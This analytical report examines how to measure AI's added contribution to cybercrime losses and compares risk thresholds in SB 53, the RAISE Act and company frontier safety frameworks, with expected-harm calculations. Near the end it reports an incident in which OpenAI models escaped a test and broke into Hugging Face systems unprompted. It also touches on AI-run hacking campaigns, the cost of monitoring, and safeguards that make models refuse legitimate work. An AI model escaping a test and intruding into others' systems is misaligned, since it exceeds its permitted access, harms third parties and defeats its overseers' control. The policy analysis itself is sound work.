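Suppose a gang uses AI to write every message in a series of scams and steals $1 million. If its old scripts would have brought in $900,000, AI caused only $100,000 of the loss, even though the gang used it in every scam. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms, AI as of October 2025 raises yearly losses 2.4-fold, which by the same reasoning would make AI responsible for 58% of the total. That share comes from expert estimates, not observed losses.

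The best evidence that a particular attack depended on AI would be records of the attacker trying and failing without it, then succeeding with it. Investigators could use chat logs to identify steps the attacker did not understand, but they would also have to rule out other help, such as a purchased hacking tool or a more skilled partner. Heavy use of AI does not prove that the attack depended on it. The highest-scoring attacker in Anthropic's data, who ran an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025, had Claude carry out much of the hacking by itself, but skilled people might have broken into the same networks more slowly, or into fewer of them.

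Adding up such cases would still overstate the effect on society if criminals compete for the same victims. A company that one gang extorts with AI's help might otherwise have lost money to another gang a month later.

For crime as a whole, researchers could look for sudden changes in who can use AI. When a company bans a group of attackers, for example, it could work with the police to see whether their attacks stop. If the attackers carried on with another model, the first company's model would have added little, even if AI in general had added a lot. Researchers could also use difference-in-differences, the method that economists applied to NotPetya, to compare crimes that a newly released model helps with to crimes that it does not. But attackers adopt new tools gradually, and because defenders get many of the same tools, the comparison would measure the net effect of attack and defence.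 If AI enabled $100 billion of crime and prevented another $100 billion, total losses would not change.

Because direct measurement is difficult, Lukosiute and colleagues propose a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists. The panel would follow a representative set of crimes, weighted by their share of total losses, and estimate AI's effect on each one. The weights strongly affect the overall estimate. If investment scams make up 41% of losses, as in the FBI data, they would have to grow by nearly half to raise the total by 20% on their own, while ransom payments could double with hardly any effect on the total.

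The panel would look at signs such as AI-written code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the number of people working in scam centres. Some of these signs will be hard to interpret. The panel will soon learn very little from AI-written code if nearly all programmers use AI. A fall in the number of scam-centre workers could mean that AI has replaced them or that the police have closed the centres, while a rise could mean that AI has made each worker more profitable. The panel would learn most from cases where it also knew what the same criminals could steal before they started using AI.

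## How cost estimates are used to set risk thresholds

A company cannot decide whether to release an AI model from a damage estimate alone. Two people can agree that a model would add $2 billion a year in worm damage and still disagree about releasing it, because one expects it to prevent even more damage or thinks its other benefits are worth the loss. For this reason, Halstead and Righetti call threat modelling necessary but not sufficient. Developers and lawmakers make the decision in advance when they set a risk threshold, which is the level of harm or capability at which they require safeguards.

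### The figures in use

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. The $1 billion figure determines which risks a company's plan must cover and does not cap the harm a model may cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that California penalises a developer only for breaking its own plan.

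SB 53's definition is also narrower than the worm model's. Halstead and Righetti count lost revenue, while SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property. As enacted, the law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a worm that a hacker wrote with a model's help might fall outside it.

OpenAI uses very different thresholds in two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, adopts the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 deaths. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety policy, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage. That wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI began rewriting the policy in August 2026. Halstead and Righetti give the policy's dollar figure as more than $100 billion, which is slightly too low.

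Most other company thresholds describe what a model can do and don't include a monetary amount. The table draws on the comparisons in Anterola et al. and Jackson et al.

| Document | What the cyber threshold describes | Dollar figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: doing this with zero-days in many well-defended systems, without human help | Hundreds of billions |
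| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate exploits for them | None |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) | Outcomes such as automated attacks on well-defended networks, or large-scale fraud | None |
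| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | None |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets no dollar figure either. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers and justify which ones they accept. OpenAI's tiers under the Code largely repeat the High and Critical levels in the table.

Amazon's threshold is the closest to Elite Exploit Uplift, since both concern what a moderately skilled person could do with an AI model's help. Google DeepMind's threshold is the only one in the table that mentions expected harm, which is what a threat model estimates. But Google DeepMind doesn't give a figure for "severe", so an outsider can't check whether an AI model has crossed the threshold.

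Halstead and Righetti are right that Anthropic's policy omits cyber risk. An earlier version named sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible concern and put off setting a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. But Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic's separate compliance framework includes tiers for cyber risk.

Anterola and colleagues use two releases from April 2026 to argue for common thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, which triggered safeguards under its policy. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack but triggered none under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, which weakens the contrast, but outsiders had no written rule from which to predict that decision.

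### Event size, probability and expected damage

SB 53 and OpenAI's two frameworks set a size threshold for a single event, but no yearly probability above which the risk of such an event becomes unacceptable. A threat model can estimate the event's yearly probability, or multiply that probability by the event's size to get the expected yearly damage. Rules that use size, probability and expected damage interchangeably can lead to opposite conclusions about the same risk.

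An attack that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected damage of $1 billion a year. So does a $1 billion attack that is certain to happen every year, and so do a million $1,000 thefts a year.

| Risk | Single event of at least $1 billion? | Single event of at least $100 billion? | Expected damage of at least $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
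| A certain $1 billion attack every year | Yes | No | Yes |
| A million thefts of $1,000 every year | No | No | Yes |
| 0.001% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack | Yes | Yes | No ($1 million) |

The last row shows why a threshold needs a probability as well as an event size. Almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a huge attack, so a rule based only on whether that is possible would cover nearly every capable model.

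A rare $100 billion attack may warrant more concern than a $1 billion attack every year. The larger attack could bankrupt insurers and require more repairs than the available technicians could handle, while companies can budget for a steady loss. The rare attack is also easier to overlook, since decades can pass without one.

The next table shows how much the choice matters in the worm model. It uses Halstead and Righetti's median probabilities and the same illustrative spread of costs as before, in which 95% of worms cost more than $1 billion and about 8% cost more than $100 billion.

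| Scenario | Yearly chance of a worm over $1 billion | Yearly chance of a worm over $100 billion | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.0% | 0.4% | $1.6 billion |
| 25% of class 2 can develop elite exploits | 5.5% | 0.5% | $2.3 billion |
| The same, and the other tasks are certain to succeed | 24% | 2.1% | $9.6 billion |

In the last scenario, an event of the size California uses would occur about every four years on average. A $100 billion worm would occur about once in 50 years, which is a 2% chance each year. Whether that chance is too high is a judgement about acceptable risk, and it can't be determined from any of the thresholds above.

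### Should many small crimes count?

Thresholds based on one large event mostly ignore ordinary cybercrime, even though it costs far more than worms. The argument for counting it is that losing $1,000 to a scam is no better for the victim than losing it to a worm. The scam may be worse, since scams often take individuals' savings, while large companies bear much of the cost of a worm.

Halstead and Righetti note, however, that companies design these policies for especially severe risks and handle lesser harms in other ways, such as usage rules. Banks and police forces can also respond as fraud grows, but they may get no warning of a worm.

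These are reasons to treat small crimes separately rather than leave them out. But reusing the $1 billion figure as a yearly limit for all of them would make little sense, because it is only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline. A rise far too small for any survey to detect would exceed it. A limit for everyday crime would have to be much higher, or be a percentage increase in particular crimes.

Whether losses cross a threshold also depends on what counts as one incident. The hacker whose AI agents broke into about 100 companies in October 2026 ran one campaign, but each victim suffered a separate break-in. At $6 million each, 200 such break-ins would cost $1.2 billion, which would exceed California's threshold only if they counted as a single incident.

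### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that applies to every company. If one developer adopts a weak rule, they argue, its competitors come under pressure to weaken theirs. They propose expected harm as the common unit and calculate it for each kind of attack with a simpler version of SaferAI's formula:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

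As in the worm model, they subtract the result without AI from the result with it, and then add up all kinds of attack.

Their example is a model that is as capable as Mythos Preview and that the public can use through a company's servers. They divide the $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of attack and estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause.

| Attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm |
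|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
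| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of attack by the most skilled groups | 3,272 in total | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million–$10 billion | $0.3 billion |
| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

A 20% increase on 80 million phishing attempts adds 16 million attempts. If 12% of these succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion.

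Nearly all these inputs are assumptions, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the values for the case without AI so that the ten kinds of attack would add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate comes from a UK AISI test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. A second method in the same paper, which multiplies SaferAI's estimates for each step, gives 8.4%. Using 8.4% would lower the total only to about $52 billion, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes.

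A larger problem is that the calculation applies only part of the paper's equation. It counts only the extra attempts and assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from AI. If their success rates for the first six kinds of attack also rose to the levels in the table, phishing alone would add $35 billion and the total would be about $164 billion.

The harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues assume that open weights would double the $67.9 billion in added annual harm under public access, while safety filters would cut that amount to $39.3 billion and limiting access to trusted customers would cut it to $0.3 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce it to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The required level ranges from about 0.7% to 7% across the 90% interval for the cost of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues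 present the 1.5% as a target for auditors and do not claim that any company meets it.

Anterola and colleagues note that the $1 billion in this calculation is a yearly total, while SB 53's is for one incident. About 73% of their total comes from the first four rows of the table, where each crime is small, so a model that exceeds $1 billion would not necessarily cause a catastrophe under Californian law.

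### From a damage limit to a test result

A company can't observe the damage a model might cause before releasing it, so it needs a test result to stand in for the damage limit. Anterola and colleagues propose starting enhanced safeguards once a model completes the whole 32-step attack at least some of the time with a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so, but GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

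They say this trigger is based on the change in capability and would stand even if the harm estimates changed. It doesn't follow from their dollar figures, because their calculation gives $49.9 billion of added harm even with no complete runs, so a $1 billion limit would have required safeguards much earlier.

To avoid acting on a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, this adds no protection, because one success in any number of attempts is enough to meet the requirement. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, two successes in ten attempts would fall short, at about 3%, while six in ten would pass, at about 26%. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, and a larger computing budget could turn some failures into successes.

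The worm model can show a more direct way to work back from a limit. Suppose that society will accept no more than $1 billion a year in extra expected damage from worms. If the average worm costs $39 billion, AI may raise the yearly chance of an attack by at most 1/39, or 2.6 percentage points. With Halstead and Righetti's medians, the share of class 2 attackers who can develop elite exploits must then stay below

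0.026 / (0.96 × chance of managing the other tasks × 0.85)

Here 0.85 is the chance that somebody in class 2 is willing to attack, and 0.96 is the chance that no other class attacks anyway. The table gives the resulting trigger for three average costs.

| Average cost of a worm | AI helps only with exploits (8% manage the other tasks) | AI also makes the other tasks certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|
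| $10 billion | No result would trigger safeguards | 12% |
| $39 billion | 39% | 3% |
| $100 billion | 15% | 1% |

The 25% trigger in Elite Exploit Uplift could therefore be much too high or lower than necessary. A trigger of 3% would also be hard to test. If 3% of hackers could succeed, a study of 20 would have a 54% chance of seeing no successes. To rule out a share of 3% with 95% confidence, a study would need about 100 participants, and all of them would have to fail.

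Companies can allow for this uncertainty with a safety margin. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has done so, and it treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met that level. The caution was justified here, but one case doesn't show how often such a rule would raise a false alarm.

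### Acting on a rough estimate

Halstead and Righetti argue that an estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude can still guide decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and prevents half the damage that AI adds through worms. If that damage is between $1 billion and $10 billion, their central range, the safeguard prevents $0.5 billion to $5 billion. It is worth the money anywhere in that range, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision.

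A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year is harder to judge, because it pays for itself only if the added damage is above $4 billion a year, and the estimate is too uncertain to establish that. The same problem arises with any threshold inside the range. A limit of $1 billion a year is at the bottom of the central range, but the full uncertainty is much wider, so we cannot be confident from the model that a capability has crossed it.

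Rough estimates also make it easier to choose assumptions that give a desired result. In the table above, changing one assumption about the other tasks moves the trigger from 3% to 39%, and a company eager to release its model could defend the higher figure. Anterola and colleagues want a shared method and outside audits partly for this reason. Jackson and colleagues also favour numerical thresholds, because nobody can tell when a model is getting close to a vague one.

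An order-of-magnitude estimate is good enough for deciding which capabilities to test and whether to prepare inexpensive safeguards, but it is a poor basis for a strict legal limit because developers and regulators could each choose reasonable inputs and reach opposite conclusions.

### Benefits and the cost of safeguards

Threat models are used to estimate harm, but anyone deciding whether to release an AI model also has to weigh its benefits and the cost of safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* emphasises one benefit, that such models help defenders.

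Anterola and colleagues assume in their main estimate that defensive AI has no benefit. As a check, they suppose that it prevents some of the small crimes that AI would add. Preventing half of them lowers the total added cost from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of them still leaves about $18 billion. But this check covers only the crime that AI adds. If the same model also helped defenders prevent 14% of the $500 billion in existing crime, it would save $70 billion, more than the $67.9 billion increase. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

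Safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

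This spending also protects against attacks that no person ordered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the changes: Astra's skill and an incident in which OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The worm model does not cover such incidents because it starts with a person who wants to cause harm. An analyst who compared the full cost of the monitoring with only the harm from worms it might prevent would therefore understate its value for money.

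Users also lose benefits when a safeguard makes a model refuse legitimate work. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 80% of the misuse of a model, at a cost of $1 billion in computing and $2 billion in lost benefits to users. If misuse would otherwise cause $5 billion of damage, the safeguard prevents $4 billion of it and leaves society $1 billion better off. If misuse would cause only $1 billion of damage, the safeguard leaves society $2.2 billion worse off. The developer may weigh both cases differently, because it pays for the computing and loses customers, while other people bear most of the damage. A company that considered only its own costs would tend to set its threshold too high, which is an argument for having governments set at least the minimum standard.
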